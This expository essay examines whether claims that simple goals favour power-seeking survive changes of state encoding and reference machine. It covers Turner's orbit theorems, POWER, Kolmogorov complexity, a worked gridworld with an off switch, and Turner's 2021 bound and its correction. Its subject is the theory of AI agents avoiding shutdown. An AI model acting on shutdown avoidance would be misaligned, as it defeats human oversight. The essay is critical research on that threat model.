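# How state encoding and the choice of reference machine affect claims that simple goals favour power-seeking

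## Power-seeking, reward functions and description length

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open help achieve almost any goal. Steve Omohundro proposed a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in its usual form in 2012. Writers on AI safety use the term power-seeking when the intermediate goal is control over the future. Their standard example is an AI system that avoids shutdown, whatever its task, because it cannot complete the task once shut down.

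The hypothesis concerns "most" goals, or "a wide range" of them, so it needs some way of counting or weighing goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, paraphrases it as the claim that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals will more likely than not pursue the thing in question. This requires a probability distribution over goals. Tarsney thinks this distribution should express ignorance, meaning that if two outcomes swap their values, the resulting goal should be exactly as probable as the original. Tarsney calls such a distribution symmetric.

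Occam's razor suggests a different weighting, in which goals with shorter descriptions are more probable. Such a distribution is not symmetric in general, since swapping two values can turn a goal that takes a line to write down into one that takes a page. Unlike the symmetric distribution, it also depends on the language in which the descriptions are written. Some arguments for power-seeking rely on this kind of weighting, and whether they still hold when the language changes is a mathematical question. Answering it requires a model of agents and goals and a measure of description length.

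### Agents, rewards and optimal policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. At every time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and moves to the next state. Earlier history affects what happens next only through the current state.

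A reward function R assigns a real number to each state. It stands for the agent's goal, and in an MDP with N states it amounts to a list of N numbers. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along the path that each policy produces, usually with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected value of this sum if the transitions involve chance. A policy is optimal for R at γ if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. When γ approaches 1 the sum can grow without limit, and the natural criterion becomes average reward, the long-run mean reward per time step. Under this criterion, rewards that the agent collects only in passing drop out, and all that matters is where it ends up. A terminal state is one in which every action leads straight back to the same state.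 Modellers commonly represent shutdown this way.

The discussion from here on uses a small example. An agent begins in a state called *start* and has two actions. One leads to *candy*, a terminal state. The other leads to *wait*, where the agent can choose between two other terminal states, *chocolate* and *hug*. The agent maximises average reward, so the rewards at *start* and *wait* don't matter, and it only needs to reach the terminal state with the highest reward.

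If exactly one of these three outcomes has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, there are three possible reward functions. The agent should take the candy at once if candy is rewarded, and wait if chocolate or the hug is. If the rewarded outcome is chosen uniformly at random, waiting is therefore optimal with probability two-thirds. The probability is the same if each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, because each of the three terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

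Waiting is the power-seeking action here in the limited sense that it keeps two outcomes available, while taking the candy leaves one. The advantage of waiting depends on the agent's time horizon. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 0, the agent in effect compares only the reward at *candy* with the reward at *wait*, so each action is optimal half the time.

### Power, orbits and the meaning of "most"

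Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They hold the environment fixed and let the reward function vary. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s under a given reward function R. It measures how well an agent in s can do by that one goal, so its average over many goals measures an ability to achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to the plain average. They subtract R(s), since an agent has no control over the state it is already in, and they rescale so that the quantity stays finite as γ approaches 1. For a distribution D over reward functions, the result is

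POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of *candy* is 1/2, the mean of a single draw. The POWER of *wait* is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. All three outcomes are reachable from *start*, and its POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER, so waiting is the power-seeking choice by this definition too.

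These numbers are for the uniform distribution, however, and Turner and colleagues note that POWER is sensitive to the choice of D. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for candy and 0 elsewhere, then *candy* has a POWER of 1 and *wait* has a POWER of 0. Similarly, in their own example, a distribution concentrated on the terminal state gives that state the maximum POWER. A high-POWER action also need not be optimal for most goals. In one of their environments, with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only one third because it is a detour for most reward functions.

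They use relabellings to obtain a result that does not depend on one distribution. A relabelling permutes the states, which reassigns the rewards among them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that relabelling can produce from it. If only the three terminal states can have nonzero reward, the orbit of "1 for candy, 0 elsewhere" contains the three reward functions from the previous section.

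*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a fuller example with the same structure. In Pac-Man, a player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are assigned the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible orders rank the ghost highest. The other four rank a fruit highest, which makes survival optimal.

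Turner and colleagues call action *a* optimal for most reward functions, relative to action *b*, if in every orbit at least as many members favour *a* as favour *b*. At least half of every orbit therefore favours *a* or is indifferent between the two. The main theorems give conditions under which *a* meets this definition. One theorem requires the set of paths open to the agent after *a* to contain a copy of the set open after *b*, meaning that some way of swapping states in pairs turns every path open after *b* into one open after *a*. If the two actions also lead into parts of the environment that the agent can enter only through them, then *a* is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate.

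That condition is strict, and the candy example fails it because the route to chocolate is one step longer than the route to candy. A second theorem covers agents that maximise average reward. It requires a copy only of the places where the agent can end up, and the sets of end points must be separate. Turner and colleagues derive a corollary from it. If an agent could stay in a particular state for ever, and others like it are within reach, policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in that state. Applied to a shutdown state, the corollary implies that such policies tend to avoid shutdown.

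The proof is a counting argument, and the candy example contains all of it. Let φ be the relabelling that exchanges candy and chocolate. Take any reward function under which candy is strictly the best outcome. After the exchange chocolate is strictly the best, so waiting is optimal. Since φ never sends two different reward functions to the same place, and never leaves the orbit, the reward functions that favour candy cannot outnumber those that favour waiting. The argument does not run in the other direction, because no single exchange can turn both the chocolate-lovers and the hug-lovers into candy-lovers. (If relabellings may also move the reward to *start* or *wait*, they produce reward functions under which every policy ties, and the definition of "most" allows for ties.)

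Exchanging candy with the hug gives reward functions that all differ from those of the first exchange, so every candy-favouring member of an orbit has two counterparts that favour waiting. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this. If n relabellings each move the optimal choice from one set of outcomes to another, and never produce the same reward function twice, then within each orbit the reward functions favouring the second set outnumber those favouring the first by at least n to 1. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the screens that a player can reach only by leaving the first room vastly outnumber those reachable by staying in it. For an agent that picks its favourite final screen, the bound is roughly the ratio of the two numbers. Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. Their proof instead requires that a change in the agent's parameters can redirect its choice.

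Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises an objection to these theorems that is separate from the one about description length. Thorstad grants that power may be useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help with many of a person's aims, yet most people would not rob a bank for it. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks theorems of this family do not show this. Waiting for a better choice of sweets, for example, falls far short of that. This gap would remain even if everyone agreed on how probable each reward function is.

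The objection that does concern description length is to the word "most". The claim that at least half of an orbit favours waiting counts every member of the orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have adopted this counting measure and that some members may be likelier than others in practice. Their theorems also cover orbits of distributions, including the orbit of a distribution that favours simple rewards. Most relabelled versions of that distribution lean towards the power-seeking action, but the original may be an exception. Relabelling the states can also be read as changing their encoding, so the orbit theorem can be read as a statement about most encodings. It does not determine which reward functions get the most weight under one fixed encoding.

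### Description length and the simplicity prior

The standard measure of simplicity comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently between 1964 and 1966. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a compact account. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for reading and writing. One can list all such machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine U takes an index i and some further input, and does whatever Tᵢ would do with that input. Ordinary programming languages such as Python and Lisp are universal in this sense, so a reference machine can be treated here as a programming language.

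The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object x on the machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. It is written K_U(x). Bédard's example is a message containing the first ten billion digits of π. Sending it digit by digit takes about forty billion bits. A program with a formula for π and an instruction to stop after ten billion digits is a tiny fraction of that size, so the message has a short description although it looks random.

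An encoding turns a reward function into a string that a machine can print. One encoding puts the states in a fixed order and lists their rewards, so that "1 for candy, 0 elsewhere" might become 100. Another describes each state by a few variables, such as position or colour, and the program computes the reward from those. The same goal can have quite different description lengths under the two encodings. An analyst must therefore choose both an encoding and a reference machine before any reward function has a definite description length.

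The simplicity prior on machine U then gives each reward function the probability

P_U(R) = 2^(−K_U(R)) / Z_U,

where Z_U is the sum of the terms 2^(−K_U(R)) over all the reward functions under consideration. Each additional bit of description halves the probability. Only reward functions that some program can compute have a finite description, so the prior leaves out all the rest.

The formula only makes sense if Z_U is finite. If all 2^n strings of length n could serve as programs, each length could contribute as much as 1 to the sum, and the total could be infinite. To prevent this, Leonid Levin and Chaitin introduced a requirement in the 1970s that no valid program for the machine be the beginning of another. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of length n has an interval of length 2^(−n), and under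 the requirement no two intervals overlap. Their lengths therefore sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so Z_U is also at most 1. From here on, K_U refers to description length on a machine that meets this requirement.

Some authors instead define the prior as the probability that U prints x when fair coin flips supply the bits of its program. This definition counts every program for x, not just the shortest. The difference hardly matters, because the coding theorem shows that the two quantities agree to within a fixed factor that depends only on the machine. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem with its constants. No program can compute K_U for every string, so nobody can simply calculate the weight that the prior gives to a realistic class of reward functions, and arguments about it have to rely on bounds. Turner derived one such bound for power-seeking in 2021.

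### The invariance theorem

If every choice of U gave unrelated lengths, the definition would be of little use. The invariance theorem shows that the lengths are related. In *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) it carries Kolmogorov's name and the date 1965. For two reference machines U and V of the standard kind, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

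To prove this, let q be the shortest program for x on V. Since U is universal, there is a fixed string v, an interpreter for V written in the language of U, that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. Then v followed by q is a program for x on U with length K_V(x) + |v|. The shortest program for x on U can be no longer than this, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|. The string v does not depend on x. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives a second interpreter u and the bound K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. Let c be the length of the longer interpreter. It is often called the compiler constant because it bounds the length added by translating from one language to the other.

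The qualifier "of the standard kind" is needed because, as Bédard points out, a machine can be universal and still violate the theorem. One example is a machine that accepts input only in unary notation, where writing the number one thousand takes a thousand symbols. The proof requires a machine that can read the other machine's program unchanged, directly after the interpreter. Every common programming language can do this.

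The theorem sets no upper limit on c, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large, with a very great effect on short strings. Kolmogorov was more hopeful, supposing in a remark reproduced in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) that reasonable choices of machine would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but a reward function on a small MDP may need only a handful of bits in total.

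### From bits to odds

A constant difference in bits turns into a constant factor in probability. From the theorem,

2^(−c) ≤ 2^(−K_U(R)) / 2^(−K_V(R)) ≤ 2^c,

so that moving from one machine to the other can multiply or divide the weight of any reward function by up to 2^c. For c = 10 that is a factor of about a thousand. For c = 100, at the lower end of what Kolmogorov had in mind, it is a factor of about 10^30.

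The odds in favour of power-seeking are a ratio of two such weights. Let A be the set of reward functions for which the power-seeking action is strictly optimal, and B the set for which its alternative is strictly optimal. On machine U the odds are P_U(A)/P_U(B), and the normalising sum Z_U cancels. Moving to another machine can both multiply the weight of A by up to 2^c and divide the weight of B by up to 2^c, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c).

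Changing each description length by one bit can reverse the result in the candy example. In one toy language, the three reward functions have the codewords 00, 01 and 10. Each has a length of 2 and a weight of 1/4, so the prior is uniform and waiting is optimal with probability 2/3. A second language uses 0 for the candy reward, 100 for chocolate and 101 for the hug. The weights are now 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, and after normalisation waiting is optimal with probability 1/3. The odds that waiting is optimal fall from 2:1 to 1:2, a factor of 4, which is the largest change the bound allows for c = 1.

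The invariance theorem is most useful when description lengths can grow without limit, because the fixed constant c then becomes small by comparison. For a finite list of reward functions, the existence of such a constant is trivial, because any two ways of assigning finite lengths to the list differ by at most some number. A good estimate of c could help, but getting one from the theorem requires writing the interpreters and measuring their lengths.

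Changing the reference machine does little harm in sequence prediction. Suppose a predictor with a simplicity prior guesses the successive bits of a sequence generated by a program. The sequence's description length gives a bound on the total number of wrong guesses. A different reference machine changes that bound by a constant, which hardly matters over an endless sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans its actions by weighting all computable environments by their simplicity. There can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and a bad choice of universal machine can drastically change what the agent does. AIXI's simplicity prior is over environments, not reward functions, so this result does not apply directly to claims about simple goals. It does show that a guarantee adequate for bounding prediction errors may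 be inadequate when the prior is used to choose actions.

The claim that most simple reward functions favour power-seeking is also a comparison. It is true on a given machine, under a given encoding, if the odds P(A)/P(B) exceed 1. If the odds exceed 2^(2c), the claim also holds on every machine whose description lengths differ from the first machine's by at most c bits. Otherwise, the claim can be true on one machine and false on another, even when both satisfy the invariance theorem. Is agreement up to a constant factor enough to support the claim? If not, what about the environment, the encoding or the machine could provide the missing support?

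## A 16-cell grid described in two languages

A robot moves on a 4 by 4 grid. Each cell has a row number and a column number from 0 to 3. Cell (0,0) is an off switch, and a robot that enters it stays there for good. From any other cell, the robot can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. It can travel between any two of the other 15 cells without entering the off switch. It starts in one of these 15 cells and maximises average reward. The grid and the languages used to describe it are invented for illustration.

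Since the robot can stay in any cell forever, its best policy is to go to a cell with the highest reward and stay there. Shutdown is strictly optimal if (0,0) has a higher reward than every other cell, and avoiding shutdown is if some other cell has a higher reward than (0,0). If (0,0) ties with another cell for the highest reward, both are optimal.

If the cells' rewards are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each cell is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 1/16, and avoiding it is optimal with probability 15/16. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' corollary about states in which an agent can stay forever, since the off switch is one of 16 such states. Under a simplicity prior, the two probabilities depend on the language used to describe the grid.

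### Counting the weights

Language A describes goals by coordinates. Each program gives a reward of 1 to a set of cells and 0 to the others. A program that begins with 0 rewards a whole row or column. The next bit indicates which of the two it is, and two more bits give its number, so there are eight of these programs, each 4 bits long. A program that begins with 1 rewards a single cell and uses two bits for the row and two for the column, so there are 16 of these, each 5 bits long. No program is the beginning of another. The weights add to 8 × 1/16 + 16 × 1/32 = 1, so they need no normalising.

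Only one of the 24 goals, the reward for cell (0,0), makes shutdown strictly optimal, and its weight is 1/32. The other 15 single-cell goals have a total weight of 15/32, and the six lines that miss the switch have 12/32, so the goals that favour avoiding shutdown total 27/32. The remaining 4/32 belongs to row 0 and column 0. Each contains the switch and three other cells, so under either goal the robot earns 1 per step whether it is on or off.

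Language B stores an on/off flag before anything else. The program 0 rewards being off. A program made of 1 followed by an A-program rewards whatever that A-program rewards. Being off means being in cell (0,0), so this goal now has two programs, 0 and 110000. The simplicity prior uses the shorter one, so the goal's weight rises from 1/32 to 1/2. Every other goal's program becomes one bit longer, which halves its weight. The weights sum to 63/64, and dividing each weight by this total gives the last column of the table.

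| Goals | Number | Best choice | Bits in A | Weight in A | Bits in B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell (0,0) | 1 | Shutdown | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 32/63 |
| Any other single cell | 15 | Avoidance | 5 | 15/32 | 6 | 15/63 |
| Rows 1–3 and columns 1–3 | 6 | Avoidance | 4 | 12/32 | 5 | 12/63 |
| Row 0 and column 0 | 2 | Either | 4 | 4/32 | 5 | 4/63 |

In language B, shutdown is therefore strictly optimal for 32/63 of the weight, just over half, and avoidance for 27/63. The grid, the robot's possible moves and the best policy for each goal are the same as before, but the odds in favour of avoidance have fallen from 27:1 to 27:32, a factor of 32. No description length has changed by more than four bits, and for c = 4 the invariance theorem allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 256.

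The reversal persists on larger grids. Suppose the grid has n rows and n columns, with n a power of 2, and language A still divides its weight equally between lines and single cells. Shutdown's share of the weight in language A is then 1/(2n²), which is less than one in two million for n = 1,024. In language B, its share stays just above one half however large n is, because the program for being off remains one bit long.

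The flag can also shift the weights in the opposite direction. In language C, the program 0 rewards running, meaning every cell except (0,0), and a program that begins with 1 continues with an A-program, as before. No A-program describes the running goal, so program 0 duplicates none of them and the total weight is 1. The running goal has a weight of 32/64 and favours avoidance, which brings avoidance to 59/64. Goals that favour shutdown have a weight of 1/64, and those that leave the robot indifferent have 4/64.

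A language that can test for one value of a two-valued flag should arguably be able to test for the other with an equally short program. Language D does this, using 00 for being off, 01 for running, and 1 followed by an A-program for everything else. Shutdown then has 16/63 of the weight, avoidance 43/63 and indifference 4/63, so storing a flag does not by itself reverse the conclusion. In language B, the reversal also depends on "off" having a shorter program than "running".

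POWER behaves differently from these counts. The POWER of the off switch is its average reward, which is 5/32 in language A and 36/63 in language B. These averages include the row 0 and column 0 goals, which also reward the off switch. For any other cell, POWER approaches 1 in both languages as the discount rate approaches 1, because every goal rewards some cell that the robot can still reach. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the power-seeking action under both priors, but in language B it is not optimal for goals with most of the prior weight.

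The ties depend on the use of average reward. If a robot starts in cell (1,0), discounts future reward and has row 0 as its goal, shutdown becomes strictly optimal because the off switch is one step away and the nearest other rewarded cell is two steps away. In language A, shutdown's share rises from 1/32 to 3/32. This change comes from the robot's discounting and starting position, whereas the move from A to B changed only the description of the goals.

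### Coordinates or a status flag

Language A suits a navigation task. If the robot delivers parcels, its designers' goals are places, and the off switch is a place like any other. Language A names each cell by its coordinates, so naming the switch takes as many bits as naming any of the other 15 cells. Naming a row or column takes slightly fewer bits because it needs one coordinate instead of two.

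Language B suits the robot's own record of its condition. It makes sense for such a record to begin with whether the robot is on, because a position reading is useful only while it is running. An entry for a robot that is off can stop after the first bit, and that entry is also the program for the goal "be off". Good compression may lead to the same layout. The standard rule for an efficient code gives a state with probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so if the robot is off half the time, "off" should have a one-bit code.

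The same reasoning can lead to language C if the log has a short code for "running", as it might for a server that is almost never down. An engineer could defend either choice as a way to save storage. In this example, which goals count as simple depends on how often the machine is on and how its log is formatted, though neither is evidence about the machine's goals.

None of these languages is a universal machine. Language A has no loops or arithmetic and can express only 24 of the 65,536 ways to reward some set of cells. It cannot express the goal of running, so no constant bounds the difference in that goal's description length between A and C, as one would for two standard universal machines. The grid also can't be used to estimate how a language such as Python would divide the weight between goals that favour shutdown and goals that favour avoidance, since Python can express many goals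 that the toy languages cannot.

### Gridworld experiments

No published gridworld experiment appears to sample reward functions by description length and then measure how often avoiding shutdown is optimal. Related experiments measure power under other distributions of rewards, penalise long descriptions of goals or environments for other purposes, or change how an agent sees the grid.

In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris measured POWER on a 3 by 3 grid, in a maze and on an irregular grid of 220 cells. On the small grid, POWER was highest in the centre and lower in the corners, which is consistent with POWER reflecting the number of nearby options. In the maze, short-sighted agents had high POWER at every junction, while far-sighted agents had high POWER mainly near the middle. Harris drew each cell's reward independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Renaming the cells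 doesn't change that distribution, so the choice between coordinates and a status flag could not have affected the results.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which an agent can step on buttons that lengthen the game. They train the agent with a reward that encourages it to choose at random among the possible lengths, so that it does not tend to prolong its own operation. Because the experimenters designed the reward themselves, its probability under a prior is not at issue.

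A prior that does penalise long descriptions of goals comes from psychology. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer what someone wants from the path that person takes across a map with three locations. In the model, a desire is an expression that combines locations with the words *And*, *Or* and *Then*, and longer expressions are less probable. The model's predictions for 19 images of such paths had a correlation of 0.92 with the judgements of 33 participants. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model that kept the length penalty but considered only whether a path satisfied a desire, ignoring how likely the desire was to produce that path.

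This is some evidence that a length penalty is compatible with how people attribute goals. It does not test the penalty, because both models included it, and the travellers on the map had no off switch. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also note that people probably use other building blocks, such as *If*, *Any* and *Not*, and that different building blocks may need different priors. A grammar with *Not* could express "anywhere but the switch" in a few symbols, which would bring it closer to language C.

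Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, came closer to drawing from a simplicity prior on an actual machine. They generated random programs in a modified version of BF, a language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment that supplies observations and rewards. Longer programs were less likely to be generated. They then tested learning agents in these environments, using 10,000 samples for most agents.

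Legg and Veness also altered the reference machine. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, used more cells for observations, and reversed the order in which a program outputs its observation and reward. The results were qualitatively the same, although learning took longer with more symbols or observation cells. Legg and Veness describe this as robustness to minor modifications and call for tests on further machines. All their variants were closely related to one language. They also compared agents' average scores, which provide little evidence of whether a majority of goals would favour a particular action.

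In their design, the first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. Adding such a bit to language A would create 24 new goals that penalise a line or a cell. A penalty on most cells leaves the robot indifferent, since the robot can avoid the penalty whether it is on or off. Goals that favour shutdown would then have 1/64 of the weight, goals that favour avoiding it 32/64, and goals that leave the robot indifferent 31/64. The odds of avoidance against shutdown would rise from 27:1 to 32:1, but avoidance would be strictly optimal for only half of the goals by weight.

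Legg and Veness also describe tests by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who used MDPs with 3, 6 and 9 states. They estimated an environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with the program gzip. This estimate is easy to compute, but it depends on both the compressor and how one writes the description. Like the BF tests, these tests measured how well agents perform and did not cover shutdown.

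Experiments with trained agents give more direct evidence about encodings. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a 13 by 13 maze that also contained a dish. In most training mazes the cheese lay on the dish, so going to the dish earned the same reward as going to the cheese. The mouse received the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, with one each for the walls, its own position and the cheese. The experimenters varied the number of identical channels showing the dish's position.

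With a single dish channel, all the training methods were fairly good at producing agents that went for the cheese when it was away from the dish. With more channels, standard training on randomly generated mazes became significantly more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, even though the maze and the training reward were the same in every case. Methods that select mazes where the agent does badly were much less affected, because they trained the agent more often on mazes where the cheese and dish were apart.

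The extra channels add no information about the maze, so the encoding itself clearly influences which goal the agent learns. Description length probably does not explain this effect. The shortest program for "go to the dish" needs to read only one copy of a channel, so adding copies does not shorten it. The copies do give a neural network more inputs from which to learn the position of the dish. A simplicity prior over programs would not predict the effect without a further assumption about how networks learn.

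Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced a similar preference to the way images store colour. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a 5 by 5 maze and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents preferred the gem to a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

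Digital images store yellow as a combination of red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents had learned to detect the goal through one of these colour channels. An agent that relied on the green channel would treat a green line much like a yellow one. Changing only the random seed could change which channel an agent used. Across 100 agents, preference between green and red lines explained about 56% of the variation in preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the colours of objects and backgrounds but kept the red-green-blue format throughout, so they did not directly compare two encodings, though their explanation is well supported.

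Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later trained 108 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach objects of various colours and shapes, then tested them on pairs of objects they had not met in training. An agent's choices were mostly consistent with a single ranking of the objects. Objects that shared the training goal's shape tended to attract agents more than objects that shared its colour, and a cross was the most influential shape. These agents also received red-green-blue images, so the image format does not by itself determine which feature a learned goal will follow.

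## A 2021 bound on power-seeking under a simplicity prior

In 2021, Alexander Turner, first author of the paper on the orbit theorems, derived a general lower bound on the weight of power-seeking goals. The bound applies to universal reference machines, as opposed to toy languages, in any environment that meets the conditions of those theorems.

Turner argued against the hope that, even if most relabelled versions of a goal favour power-seeking, the goals people can state briefly are safe and dangerous ones take special effort to write down. The argument starts from Minesweeper, a game in which some squares of a grid hide mines. Suppose that for every safe square, its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. Given a short program that picks a safe square, one can write another that runs it and swaps the two coordinates. The new program hits a mine and is only a few bits longer, so safe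 programs cannot be much shorter than the shortest dangerous ones.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Seek be the set of computable reward functions for which the power-seeking action is strictly optimal, and Alt the set for which one particular alternative is strictly optimal. Let φ be a relabelling that turns every member of Alt into a member of Seek. Turner's theorem is

P_U(Seek) ≥ 2^(−C) × P_U(Alt), with C = K_U(φ) + O(1).

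Here K_U(φ) is the description length of φ on the machine U, and O(1) is a number of bits that depends on U but not on φ or any reward function.

The proof starts with a map φ that swaps the environment's states in pairs, which exists under the conditions of Turner and colleagues' theorems. For a reward function R in Alt, let φR be the reward function that gives each state the reward R gives to its partner. As in their counting argument, φR is in Seek, and no two members of Alt have the same φR. The weight of Seek is therefore at least the sum of P_U(φR) over all R in Alt. Whether φR belongs to Seek does not depend on the reference machine or the state encoding.

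Both enter when one asks how long a program for φR has to be. One such program consists of the shortest program for R, the shortest program for φ, and some connecting code that looks up each state's reward under its partner's name. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where one part stops and the next starts without a separator. This gives

K_U(φR) ≤ K_U(R) + K_U(φ) + O(1).

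The reference machine determines all of these lengths. The connecting code, for example, is short in a language with convenient function calls but may be long in another. The encoding matters most for K_U(φ). If paired states differ in a single variable, φ may just be "flip that variable", which takes a few symbols regardless of the number of states. If the encoding gives the same states arbitrary serial numbers, φ may have to list every pair. The encoding also affects K_U(R), but that term appears on both sides of the comparison between a goal and its relabelled version.

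What remains is arithmetic. P_U(φR) is at least 2^(−C) × P_U(R), and adding this up over all R in Alt gives the theorem.

The inequality is trivial if Alt has zero weight. Turner thought this could not happen, and pointed out that it would offer little reassurance, because power-seeking would then be at least tied for optimal under every computable reward function.

### The correction

Turner at first described C as a reasonably small constant that did not depend on the MDP, arguing that a program can find φ by brute force. The program lists the permutations of the states, tests each against the formal conditions of the relevant theorem, and stops at the first that passes. The same program works for every MDP, so its length seemed to be fixed.

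However, the program needs a description of the MDP to test a permutation, and the length of that description counts even if it is supplied as an input. Otherwise, every string would have a tiny description length, because a program that copies its input can print any string. Turner accepted this and corrected the result. The search argument shows only that K_U(φ) is at most the description length of the MDP, including the situation in question, plus a constant. The guarantee therefore weakens as environments become more complex.

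The bound depends heavily on the estimate of C. Turner's illustration used 15 bits, which gives a factor of 1/32,768. A chance of that order would deserve attention if the outcome were catastrophic. A commenter later argued that even for a very simple MDP the search program would need far more than 100 bits, because it must represent the environment and carry out the test. At 100 bits the factor is about one in 10^30. The commenter added that the relabelled reward functions might happen to have shorter programs, though the proof does not show that they do.

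φ can often be described more briefly than by searching for it. For an agent that maximises average reward and can stay in any of N states, exchanging the shutdown state with one other state is enough, and naming two states takes about 2 log₂ N bits. That is 8 bits on the 16-cell grid and 40 bits on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. More elaborate relabellings take more bits. Any permutation of 16 states can be specified in 45 bits by giving its place in a list of all 16! of them, but doing the same for 1,000 states takes about 8,530 bits. The description of φ therefore still gets longer as the environment grows, slowly if one exchange is enough and quickly if φ has to match whole regions state by state.

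In some environments, no suitable φ exists. A critic of the orbit theorems gave the example of a Pac-Man game in which at least one ghost moves at random. A player who dies at once stays on one particular final screen for ever, but a player who survives cannot be sure of reaching any particular final screen, because each screen includes the ghosts' positions. Exchanging states cannot turn a certain outcome into a random one, so the conditions fail and Turner's bound does not apply. Whether the bound applies therefore depends partly on what the modeller includes in a state, a choice that comes before how to encode it.

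### How loose the bound is

Turner agreed that the bound looks weak but expected the true ratio to be higher, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The proof counts only the power-seeking goals produced by applying one relabelling to a goal in Alt, but many power-seeking goals have programs that don't use a relabelling. An MDP with N states also has N! permutations, and for any given reward function, at least half of them produce one that favours power-seeking or is indifferent to it. Turner found it implausible that all of these permutations would have long descriptions.

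The 16-cell grid shows both effects. In language B, the goal of being off takes one bit and the goal of being in any other single cell takes six. Exchanging the off switch with another cell therefore adds five bits, and the bound from that one exchange is 1/32 of shutdown's share of 32/63, or 1/63. Using all 15 possible exchanges raises the bound to 15/63. Goals that reward a whole row or column without the switch add a further 12/63. Relabelling "be off" could not produce these goals, because each rewards four cells. The true share of avoidance is therefore 27/63, which is 27 times the single-exchange bound. Shutdown still has the larger share, so a very loose bound does not imply that power-seeking goals are in the majority.

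Rohin Shah, a co-author of the orbit theorems, once suggested that every reward function that does not favour power-seeking has many power-seeking counterparts, each longer by at most a small constant, which would raise the guarantee. A commenter objected that the description must also specify which counterpart is meant. Picking one of n takes about log₂ n bits, which divides its weight by n, so the n counterparts together weigh no more than one would without those extra bits. Shah first amended the claim to include the extra log₂ n bits. After the commenter pointed out that the supposedly small constant also had to contain the whole MDP, Shah retracted the original argument but still thought that similar results probably held in practice.

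The objection follows from Kraft's inequality. If no relabelling's program is the beginning of another's, the terms 2^(−K_U(φ)) sum to at most 1 over all relabellings φ. The method therefore guarantees the relabelled versions of a goal, in total, at most the weight of the goal itself, and less once the connecting code is included. However many relabellings there are, this method cannot prove that power-seeking goals have most of the weight. If they do have most of it, some of them must have shorter programs than the method provides. This happens in language A, where every single cell takes five bits and the exchange adds no bits.

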